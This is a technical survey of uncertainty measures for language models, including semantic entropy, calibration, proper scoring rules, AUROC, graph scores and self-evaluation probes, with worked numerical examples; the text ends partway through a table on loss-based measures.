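# Uncertainty measures for language models: defined quantities and scores that track errors

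## What a measure of a language model's uncertainty might measure

Uncertainty quantification for language models means attaching a number to a model's output that indicates how much a user should doubt it. Users need this number because a language model produces fluent text whether or not the text is true. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that gave the wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then, when the user asked, put its confidence at 100%. With a better number, a program could withhold the answer, look up the fact or pass the question to a person.

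Researchers have proposed dozens of these numbers, called uncertainty scores. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 of them in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and noted that the field has no agreed formal definition of what they are meant to estimate. Unless someone has defined what a score estimates, there is no way to show that a score of 0.3 should have been 0.6.

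### From tokens to answers

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer a to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

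M(a | x) = M(a₁ | x) × M(a₂ | x, a₁) × M(a₃ | x, a₁, a₂) × …

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give an answer with probability 0.68. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give one with probability 0.36, so a long answer can have a low probability even though each token was nearly certain.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the answers vary. The software divides every z by T before applying softmax. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so "the model's distribution" is ambiguous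 without a stated temperature.

A question has too many possible answers to list, so researchers sample several from the model, often around ten, and treat the sample as an approximation of the whole distribution.

### A score for the question or for the answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use the question of which city Zeus was the patron god of. Suppose three samples come back: "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". The usual measure of how spread out they are is entropy,

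H(M) = −Σ M(a) ln M(a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the three strings count as three answers with probability 1/3 each, the entropy is 1.10 nats. If the first two count as one answer because they mean the same, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy drops to 0.64, a figure that researchers call semantic entropy.

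Either figure describes the question as a whole, while a confidence describes one answer, here 2/3 for Olympia and 1/3 for Corinth. Lin and colleagues write U(x) for uncertainty and C(x, a) for confidence. They compare uncertainty to the variance of a bell curve, which describes the whole curve, and confidence to the distance of a single point from the mean. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, warn that U(x) need not lie between 0 and 1 and is not the probability that the model's chosen answer is correct.

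Much of the literature ignores the distinction. Shorinwa and colleagues treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as mostly interchangeable, and Agnimo and colleagues count answer-level scores as stand-ins for a question-level one. But Lin and colleagues found that confidence was the better guide to whether a given answer was correct. One would expect this, since a question-level score gives the answers Olympia and Corinth the same number, and they cannot both be right.

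### Three candidate targets

A score might be meant to measure the spread of the model's own answers. Entropy defines this spread exactly. It depends only on the model, the prompt and the temperature, not on any facts about the subject of the question.

It might aim instead at the gap between the model's answer distribution M and the true one, P. The standard measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

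KL(P‖M) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / M(a)],

which is zero only when the two distributions match and becomes large when the model gives little probability to an answer that is in truth likely. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) builds a definition of uncertainty on it, token by token. Its measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between P and M, and this splits into two parts:

−Σ P(a) ln M(a) = H(P) + KL(P‖M).

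The term H(P) is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because the question has several possible or valid answers. The KL term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more information. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate the aleatoric kind with tomorrow's temperature and the epistemic kind with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini gave that digit as 6, but it is 5. Lin and colleagues use the question "when did the Philadelphia Eagles win their latest Super Bowl", which had two defensible answers in 2023 because the team won the 2017 season's title in February 2018. Adding the word "season" to the question removes the ambiguity, so this uncertainty is irreducible only for the question as worded.

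Most users want an uncertainty measure to estimate the probability that a particular answer is correct, Pr(C = 1 | x, a). C is 1 if the correctness function labels the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The correctness function is the rule or model that labels answers in an evaluation.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer shows how the three quantities differ. Its entropy is zero because its answers have no spread. Its accuracy is also zero, and its KL divergence from the truth is infinite because it gives the right answer no probability. A low uncertainty score for this model would correctly reflect the spread of its answers but give no warning that they are wrong.

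The same thing happens in less extreme cases. The table uses a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and gives spread and gap in nats.

| Truth | Model's probabilities for A and B | Spread, H(M) | Gap, KL(P‖M) | Probability that A is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Only B is right | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.61 | 0 |
| A and B equally valid | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.61 | 1 |
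| A and B equally valid | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A is right | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |

The first three rows have the same spread, so no function of the spread can distinguish them. In the third row, the model settles on one reading of a question that has several, which *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls ambiguity collapse. In the fourth row, the spread is large although nothing is wrong with the model.

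Real models do repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong and picked out the consistent errors, where all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer. On two question sets, larger Qwen and Llama models made about as many consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. The consistent errors also differed between models. A large Llama model made the same consistent mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model got consistently wrong, which counts against the idea that both were copying a popular misconception.

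*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and put a mild distraction before them, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These models had the knowledge but failed to use it under the new prompt. The KL gap can be wide for one wording of a question and narrow for another, so "lack of knowledge" describes it only loosely.

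*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* generalizes from failures like these to argue that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, and that the field has mistaken this for a measure of correctness. The description fits scores that compare sampled answers. Whether it is an objection to those scores depends on what the user wanted to measure.

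Measuring the gap requires a true distribution P, and "true" can mean two things. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, P reflects the randomness of the text a model learns from. In a quiz, P covers only correct answers. Suppose 30% of web pages give the same wrong date for some event and the rest give the right one. A model that gives the wrong date in 30% of its samples and the right one in the rest has no gap to the text but a gap of 0.36 nats to the facts. Most questions also have no known P, so nobody can compute the gap for them. For this reason, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built two sets of ambiguous questions with known answer distributions.

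Another definition of epistemic uncertainty does not use P. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sets out this Bayesian version, which considers all the settings of a model's weights that the training data leave plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the average entropy of the answer under each setting, and epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is large when the settings disagree. This definition and the KL gap can give opposite results. If every plausible setting gives the same wrong answer, the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty is zero while the KL gap is infinite.

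For a settled question and a fixed answer, the probability of being correct is either 0 or 1. It takes values in between only across a group of cases. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) specifies such a group for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. Its target is the share of runs that would succeed if one restarted the agent many times from the same point. The paper defines this share relative to a particular benchmark, environment and way of running the agent, so changing any of these may change the correct value.

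### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Whoever offers a probability of being correct takes on a testable commitment. A confidence S is calibrated if

Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t for every value t,

so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average departure from this. Evaluators sort n answers into bins of similar confidence and compute

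ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Hu and colleagues went through the technical reports of major models released since GPT-4, among them GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metric in any of them.

Calibration alone asks for little. On a set of questions where half the answers are right, a score that says 50% every time has an ECE of zero and gives no help in choosing between answers. Proper scoring rules close this loophole. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the definition with rewards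 in place of penalties, and both conventions are in use. For a forecast q of an outcome y that is 1 or 0, the two common rules are

Brier score: (q − y)²

log loss: −ln q if y = 1, and −ln(1 − q) if y = 0.

If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q = p, and the second is the lowest expected score any forecast can achieve. Expected log loss splits in the same way, into the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence of the forecast from it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* uses this split to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For other losses, the lowest achievable expected loss is called the Bayes risk.

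Some natural-looking penalties fail the test. Under the absolute error |q − y|, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. The floor of a proper score is higher where outcomes are harder to predict, so Brier scores of 0.2 in medicine and in trivia need not mean equally good forecasts.

### What a ranking cannot show

Most studies of uncertainty scores report a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Written for confidences, which should run the other way, and with R right answers and W wrong ones, it is

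AUROC = (1 / RW) × Σ [1 if c(right) > c(wrong), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A score that guesses at random gets 0.5.

If a model gives four answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first two are right, the AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Replacing each confidence c with 0.9 + c/10 gives 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The order within each pair is the same, so the AUROC is still 1, but average confidence is now 97.5% and accuracy is still 50%. The table also includes a score that gives every answer 0.5, and its ECE values are calculated with all four answers in one bin.

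| Confidences (right, right, wrong, wrong) | AUROC | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 1 | 97.5% | 0.475 | 0.47 | 1.69 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

By both proper scores, the second row is worse than a score that cannot tell the answers apart at all.

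More generally, applying any strictly increasing function to a score leaves its AUROC unchanged, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves. Such a function preserves every pairwise comparison between scores, and AUROC depends only on those comparisons. A function that merges different values into ties can change it. AUROC therefore cannot show that a score equals the quantity it is supposed to measure.

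The effect is large in practice. Raghu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B state its confidence at each step of 201 customer-service-style tasks, and the values clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. They then recalibrated the values by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual success. AUROC changed by 0.010, while the log score improved by 5.67 nats. Log loss has no upper limit, so failures at a stated confidence near 1.00 can account for much of a change this size. Before recalibration, the log score was far worse than that of always quoting the average success rate. Afterward it was 0.008 nats better, so the recalibrated confidences held almost no information beyond that average.

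AUROC is popular partly because it depends only on how a score ranks answers, so it works for scores on any scale. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that semantic entropy can exceed 100 while other scores stay between 0 and 1, and ECE makes no sense for a number that is not on a probability scale. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, describe this kind of "correctness prediction" as the usual way to evaluate an uncertainty score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) even defines a score's usefulness as its rank correlation with an indicator of risk.

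This practice has a reasonable defence. Lin and colleagues argue that a score has to rank answers well before overconfidence is worth discussing, and that a later step can fix the scale. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) treats ranking as a separate problem, useful for identifying the inputs where a model is safe to rely on. A ranking is enough to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human reviewer. But acting whenever the chance of error is below 5% requires an estimate of that chance, and the later step that supplies it needs labelled answers from the same setting.

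A ranking result also depends on which errors the test contains. When Tan and colleagues used semantic entropy to separate right answers from errors that varied between samples, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. For errors that the models repeated every time, it was between 0.36 and 0.54. The second result is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers selected those errors for their lack of spread, but it still means that the same score can perform well or poorly depending on the mix of errors.

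### Defined quantities and error-correlated heuristics

The evidence for uncertainty scores is easier to judge if we distinguish defined quantities from error-correlated heuristics. A defined quantity can be stated independently of any method for computing it, so an estimate of it can be right or wrong. Examples are the entropy of a model's answers at temperature 1, given a rule for which answers count as the same; the KL divergence from a stated distribution P; and the probability of a correct answer over a stated population of questions. An error-correlated heuristic is a score supported mainly by its tendency to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The comparison by Agnimo and colleagues tests scores as heuristics. They state that it relates each score to the quality of the answer and does not estimate the underlying target independently.

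A measure can be both a defined quantity and a score that tracks errors. Semantic entropy has a definition, but computing it requires several samples, a second model to decide which answers mean the same, and often an approximation. The approximation in Simhi and colleagues, for instance, gives every group of answers equal weight, however probable the group is. For the Zeus question, it yields 0.75 nats, while the entropy is 0.64. That value is wrong as an estimate of semantic entropy, but the approximation may rank answers just as well, and an AUROC would not reveal the difference.

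## How the scores in common use are computed

Suppose we ask a language model for the capital of Australia and sample ten answers at temperature 1. Six mean Canberra (the correct answer), three mean Sydney, and one means Melbourne. The table gives their wordings, with invented probabilities that fit these counts.

| Wording | Times sampled | Tokens | Probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
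| Canberra | 4 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| The capital is Canberra | 2 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Sydney | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These probabilities add up to 0.86. The other 0.14 belongs to wordings that did not come up in ten draws.

### Likelihood of one answer

The scores that need the least computation use only the token probabilities from generating a single answer. Greedy decoding here produces "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, so the answer has probability 0.36. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, subtract this from 1 so that the score rises with uncertainty, which gives 0.64. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* uses the negative logarithm instead, −ln 0.36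 = 1.02. The two versions rank answers identically, and both are called maximum sequence probability because they would ideally be computed from the model's most probable answer. Finding that answer would require searching all possible texts, so the greedy answer is used instead. The score can also be derived from a loss function.

The calculation gives the exact probability of one string. The probability that the model gives any answer meaning Canberra is higher, at least 0.52, because it also includes the longer wording.

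Perplexity corrects for the low probabilities of long answers by averaging over an answer's L tokens:

perplexity(a) = exp[−(1/L) ln M(a | x)].

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean in the table's last column, so it is 1.67 for "Canberra" and 1.44 for "The capital is Canberra". The longer answer is therefore more certain by perplexity, although the shorter one has the higher sequence probability and both mean the same thing.

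The correction, called length normalisation, became popular through *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), a paper on translation and speech recognition. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. They add that it has little theoretical justification, and that the assumption fails where longer answers are more uncertain. The 2020 paper describes such a case, in which a model should copy its input. A longer sentence gives the model more chances to get a token wrong, and averaging hides the one bad token. The normalised values are also not probabilities, since the five in the table alone add up to 1.98.

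Later scores weight the tokens unequally. TokenSAR deletes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and gives more weight to tokens whose deletion changes it more. In "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra" would get nearly all the weight. Claim-conditioned probability replaces a token with the model's other likely choices and uses a second model to classify which replacements preserve the meaning and which contradict it. The score is the probability of the replacements that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that preserve or contradict it. Both methods are meant to exclude uncertainty about phrasing, but neither begins by defining the quantity that the score should equal.

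### Entropy of the wordings

Predictive entropy is the entropy H(M) over all the texts that the model might produce. Researchers estimate it from N samples a₁, …, a_N:

H(M) ≈ −(1/N) Σ ln M(aₙ | x).

The average negative log-probability of the ten answers is 1.63 nats, or 0.97 with length normalisation. The first figure estimates a defined quantity, the entropy of the model's distribution over texts, but the second does not, because length-normalised probabilities do not form a distribution. If a provider returns text without probabilities, one can compute the entropy from the shares of the five wordings (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1), which gives 1.47 nats.

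The average is unbiased only if the samples come from the same distribution as the probabilities in the formula. Common sampling settings break this condition. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample at temperature 1 but restrict each step to the 50 most probable tokens, and then to the smallest set of those that holds 90% of the probability. The estimate is also noisy, because the negative logarithm of a rare text's probability is large. The single "Melbourne" adds 2.81 to the sum, and each "Canberra" adds 1.02.

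### Semantic entropy

Much of that entropy comes from the choice between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which matters to nobody who wants to know the capital. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove this part. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy of the totals. In symbols, for a semantic class c,

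M(c | x) = Σ M(a | x), summed over the answers a in c,

SE(x) = −Σ M(c | x) ln M(c | x), summed over the classes.

The simplest estimate replaces the probability of each class with its share of the sample. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,

SE ≈ −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy and use it for models that return only text. When token probabilities are available, there are several other ways to estimate the same quantity, and they give different results. For the values below, each distinct wording counts once toward its group's total probability.

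| Estimate from the same ten answers | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Shares of the sample | 0.90 |
| Group probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.86 |
| The same with length normalisation | 0.75 |
| Average of −ln M(c \| x) over the ten answers | 1.06 |
| Average of −ln M(c \| x) over the three groups | 1.58 |

The bottom row is the estimator in the 2023 paper. Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased, but an unbiased estimator would have to average over answers, counting Canberra six times and Melbourne once. Vashurin and colleagues do weight the groups this way. Their formula still gives a high value here because the group totals omit wordings that weren't sampled. The 2024 version partly corrects this by rescaling the totals. It also normalises for length, which makes Canberra's total 1.29 before rescaling, too high for a probability.

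All five estimates assume the answers are already grouped, and the grouping depends on an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one statement implies another. Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They attach the question to each answer, since "Canberra" alone implies nothing, and put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. When they checked 300 generations by hand, the classifier was right more than nine times in ten. Farquhar and colleagues instead prompt GPT-3.5 to choose among the same three labels. Lin and colleagues use a looser threshold, merging two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions.

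A stricter matching rule produces more groups and so a higher entropy. If the classifier failed to match the two wordings for Canberra, the groups would have 4, 2, 3 and 1 members and the estimate would rise from 0.90 to 1.28. The right grouping is sometimes unclear. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the 2024 method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so gave a high entropy, although the difference probably did not matter to the person asking. To save time, the algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, which assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. If the classifier's judgments violate this assumption, the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

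Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may both be accurate but share few facts. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into single claims and, for each claim, have a model write questions that the claim would answer. They sample three new answers to each question, compute semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, and average over the questions. The result depends on which questions the model writes.

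By 2026 semantic entropy had many descendants. *Position* names Semantic Alphabet Estimation, Semantic Energy, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy and Kernel Language Entropy among them.

### Graph scores

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers is the same. Lin and colleagues object that some pairs are only partly similar. For example, "Olympia" and "Greece", as answers to their question about Zeus, are neither the same nor completely different. Their graph scores use the degree of similarity between answers and are computed from the text of the answers alone.

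The calculation starts with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of the m answers. It can be the number of words that two answers share divided by the number of words in either, or the entailment model's probability that one implies the other, averaged over both directions. These numbers form a matrix W. The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all the answers, itself included, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The normalised graph Laplacian is

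L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. If λ₁, …, λ_m are the eigenvalues of L, meaning the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not turn, the score is

U_EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

If the similarity is exactly 1 within each meaning and 0 between meanings, the ten answers about Australia give three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, so the score is 3. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected groups, so U_EigV is a continuous version of counting meanings. The score ignores how evenly the answers are spread across the meanings. A split of 8, 1 and 1 would also score 3, although its semantic entropy would be only 0.64. The score is sensitive to the similarity model. If every pair of answers with different meanings had a similarity of 0.2, the 6–3–1 split would score 1.92, and fractional similarities give no independent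 count of meanings to compare with that score.

A second score uses only the degrees:

U_Deg = 1 − (sum of the degrees) / m² = 1 − 46/100 = 0.54.

When every similarity is 0 or 1, this estimates a defined quantity, the probability that two independently sampled answers differ in meaning. Dividing one answer's degree by m gives a confidence for that answer, here 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Implementations differ on whether an answer counts as similar to itself. One score in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) averages an answer's dissimilarity to only the other nine answers, which gives 0.44 for Canberra, 0.78 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne.

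Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, show how to define the target for fractional similarities too. Their kernel entropy is minus the expected similarity of two independent samples, and it equals the lowest expected loss under a family of proper scoring rules. For all-or-nothing similarities, adding 1 gives the target of U_Deg. Their estimator is unbiased because it averages only over pairs of different samples. In the example, 18 of the 45 pairs agree, so the estimated chance of disagreement is 0.60 instead of 0.54. The theory requires a similarity that behaves like an inner product of vectors, and an entailment model's probabilities may not meet this requirement.

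Eccentricity uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors as coordinates for each answer and measures the answer's distance from the centre. With three eigenvectors, the distances are 0.26 for Canberra, 0.48 for Sydney and 0.95 for Melbourne. The score for the question is the square root of the sum of all ten squared distances, which is 1.41. The number of eigenvectors is another setting. Lin and colleagues themselves call the raw values hardly interpretable.

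Agnimo and colleagues define Kernel Language Entropy as the entropy of the eigenvalues of the matrix exp(−t(D − W)), after rescaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. The parameter t controls how far similarity diffuses through the graph. For the ten answers with all-or-nothing similarities, the score falls from 2.30 (the logarithm of the number of answers) when t is 0 toward 1.10 (the logarithm of the number of meanings) as t grows. LUQ, another score in the same comparison, is meant for long texts and averages the entailment probabilities over all pairs.

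Practitioners now often compute several of these scores from the same samples, since sampling takes most of the compute. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) draws 21 answers, computes discrete semantic entropy, two Laplacian scores and a kernel score from the last 20, and combines them into one confidence score.

### Asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), which has the model evaluate its own answer. The procedure shows the model the question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to the first option as its next output, not a count of how often the answer came up. The scores for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne might be 0.80, 0.35 and 0.05, and they need not add up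 to 1.

P(True) is meant to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues define correctness as agreement with accepted truth in the wider world. But P(True) is a next-token probability for a particular prompt, and this definition does not make it equal to the probability that the answer is correct.

In one variant of P(True), the prompt also lists five of the model's own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. The list shows the model how consistent its answers are, so the score mixes the model's judgement with agreement between samples. Iterative prompting, a way of separating ignorance from ambiguity, also puts earlier answers into the prompt. Another variant adds solved examples. Farquhar and colleagues include up to 20 questions with proposed answers labelled true or false, so their P(True) needs labelled data even though the model's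 weights don't change. Without access to token probabilities, one can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True", as Vashurin and colleagues do.

Stated confidence is even simpler to obtain, because the prompt asks the model for a number or a phrase. Vashurin and colleagues implement several forms that Tian and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model can give its answer and a probability in one reply, give them in two separate replies, list several guesses with a probability for each, or reason before answering and state its confidence afterwards. In the verbal form, the model picks an expression from a fixed list, and a table converts it into a number. "Canberra, 90%" and "Canberra, almost certain" might therefore lead to different scores. The intended quantity is again the probability that the answer is correct, but the model generates its stated confidence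 as text, so it can vary between samples. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that asking a model to judge itself adds the uncertainty of the judgement to that of the answer.

Recent variants include Confidence Introspection and SelfReflect, which *Position* groups with P(True) because they all rely on confidence that the model itself expresses.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

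While a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A classifier can learn to predict from these whether the model will answer correctly. In the simplest version, which Farquhar and colleagues use as a baseline, the classifier is a logistic regression on the final hidden state h:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from questions with known answers. The classifier then needs a single pass through the model and no sampling.

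An early version, P(IK), short for "I know", comes from the same 2022 paper as P(True). Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They gave the model an extra output that produces one probability per question, and trained the whole model, including this output, on these labels. The loss was cross-entropy, the same as the log loss in the previous section, so it is a proper scoring rule. For the question about Australia, with six right answers out of ten, a prediction of 0.6 gives the lowest expected loss.

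P(IK) thus has a defined target, the share of temperature-1 samples that are correct. This share depends on the prompt and the correctness function, and a high share need not mean that the model knows the answer in the ordinary sense. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked integers at random. For a new question, the classifier extrapolates from its training questions, so its prediction can be wrong even though the target is well defined.

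What a classifier estimates depends on the labels it is trained on. One trained on whether the greedy answer is right estimates a different quantity from P(IK). The two differ on the question about Australia, where the greedy answer is always right but sampled answers are right six times in ten. Ou and colleagues list P(IK) alongside newer methods such as HaloScope and semantic entropy probes. The probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, so even a perfect one would measure only the spread of the answers.

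Other methods use hidden states without needing answers labeled right or wrong. The Mahalanobis distance in the toolkit of Vashurin and colleagues is (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), where h is the hidden state for the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states for a set of training texts. It measures how unusual the input is compared with those texts. EigenScore is computed from the hidden states of several sampled answers, as the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix divided by the number of answers. This approximates an entropy in the space of hidden states, so its value depends on how the model represents text.

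### The choices that no definition fixes

| Family | What it needs | Quantity it estimates | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | Probability of one text; none once normalised for length | Which answer to score, length normalisation, token weights |
| Predictive entropy | Token probabilities, samples | Entropy over texts | Number of samples, temperature, dropped tokens, length normalisation |
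| Semantic entropy | Samples, an entailment model | Entropy over meanings | All of the above, entailment model and threshold, estimator |
| Graph scores | Samples, a similarity measure | Chance of disagreement or expected similarity for some; none for others | Number of samples, temperature, similarity measure, self-similarity, number of eigenvectors, t |
| P(True) | Token probabilities or repeated queries | Intended: probability that the answer is correct | Wording of the prompt, samples shown, solved examples |
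| Stated confidence | Text only | Intended: probability that the answer is correct | Wording of the prompt, number or phrase, conversion table, number of guesses |
| Hidden-state classifiers | Hidden states, usually labels | Whatever the training labels define | Training questions, labels, layer, type of classifier |

Every row should include the wording of the original question, because rewording it changes the model's distribution of answers. *Position* criticizes the scores for depending on settings that lack external justification, such as the number of samples, the entailment threshold, the temperature and the prompt.

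The complaint goes too far when applied to the number of samples. With the other settings fixed, discrete semantic entropy approaches a definite value as the sample grows, so the number of samples affects only the compute required and the accuracy of the estimate. Estimates from ten answers can be far off. A model whose true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 will give between four and eight answers meaning Canberra in about 90% of such samples. A split of 8, 2 and 0 gives 0.50 nats, and a split of 4, 4 and 2 gives 1.05. The estimate is also too low on average, by roughly 0.1 nats here, partly because Melbourne, the answer with a 0.1 share, would be missing from about a third of the samples.

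Changing the temperature, by contrast, changes the quantity itself. If each of the three answers were a single token, the same model would have a semantic entropy of 0.59 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.90 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 2. Drawing more samples cannot show which temperature is right. At temperature 0 every answer is the same, and Lin and colleagues note that all their sampling scores become useless. They drew 20 answers with each model's default settings, while Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1 and dropped the unlikely tokens. The two procedures may estimate different entropies for the same model and question.

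## Measures derived from a loss or a utility

Researchers proposed most of the scores described so far as formulas, then looked for evidence that they were useful. Another approach, from decision theory, is to first specify the loss from a wrong answer and then define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available answer.

The calculation needs a loss ℓ(a, y), the cost of answering a when the truth is y. Nobody knows the true distribution of y, so the model's distribution M stands in for it. The expected loss of an answer is then

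R(a | x) = Σ M(y | x) ℓ(a, y), summed over the possible truths y,

and the uncertainty is the lowest value that any available answer achieves:

U(x) = min R(a | x), over the available answers a.

The Bayes risk under M is the lowest expected loss that any answer can have under M. Some papers start from a utility, which is higher for better answers. If the loss is the negative of the utility, the answer with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected loss.

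Under log loss, an "answer" is a forecast q that gives a probability to every possibility. Its expected loss is the entropy H(M) plus a KL term that is zero when q = M, so the minimum is the entropy. Under zero-one loss, the model has to commit to a single answer, which costs 1 if it differs from the truth and 0 if it matches. The expected loss of a is 1 − M(a | x), the best choice is the most probable answer, and

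U(x) = 1 − max M(a | x).

Suppose a model has to name the year of an event and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to 1912, 0.3 to 1913 and 0.1 to 1950.

| Loss | What the model has to produce | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | A probability for every year | 0.90 nats |
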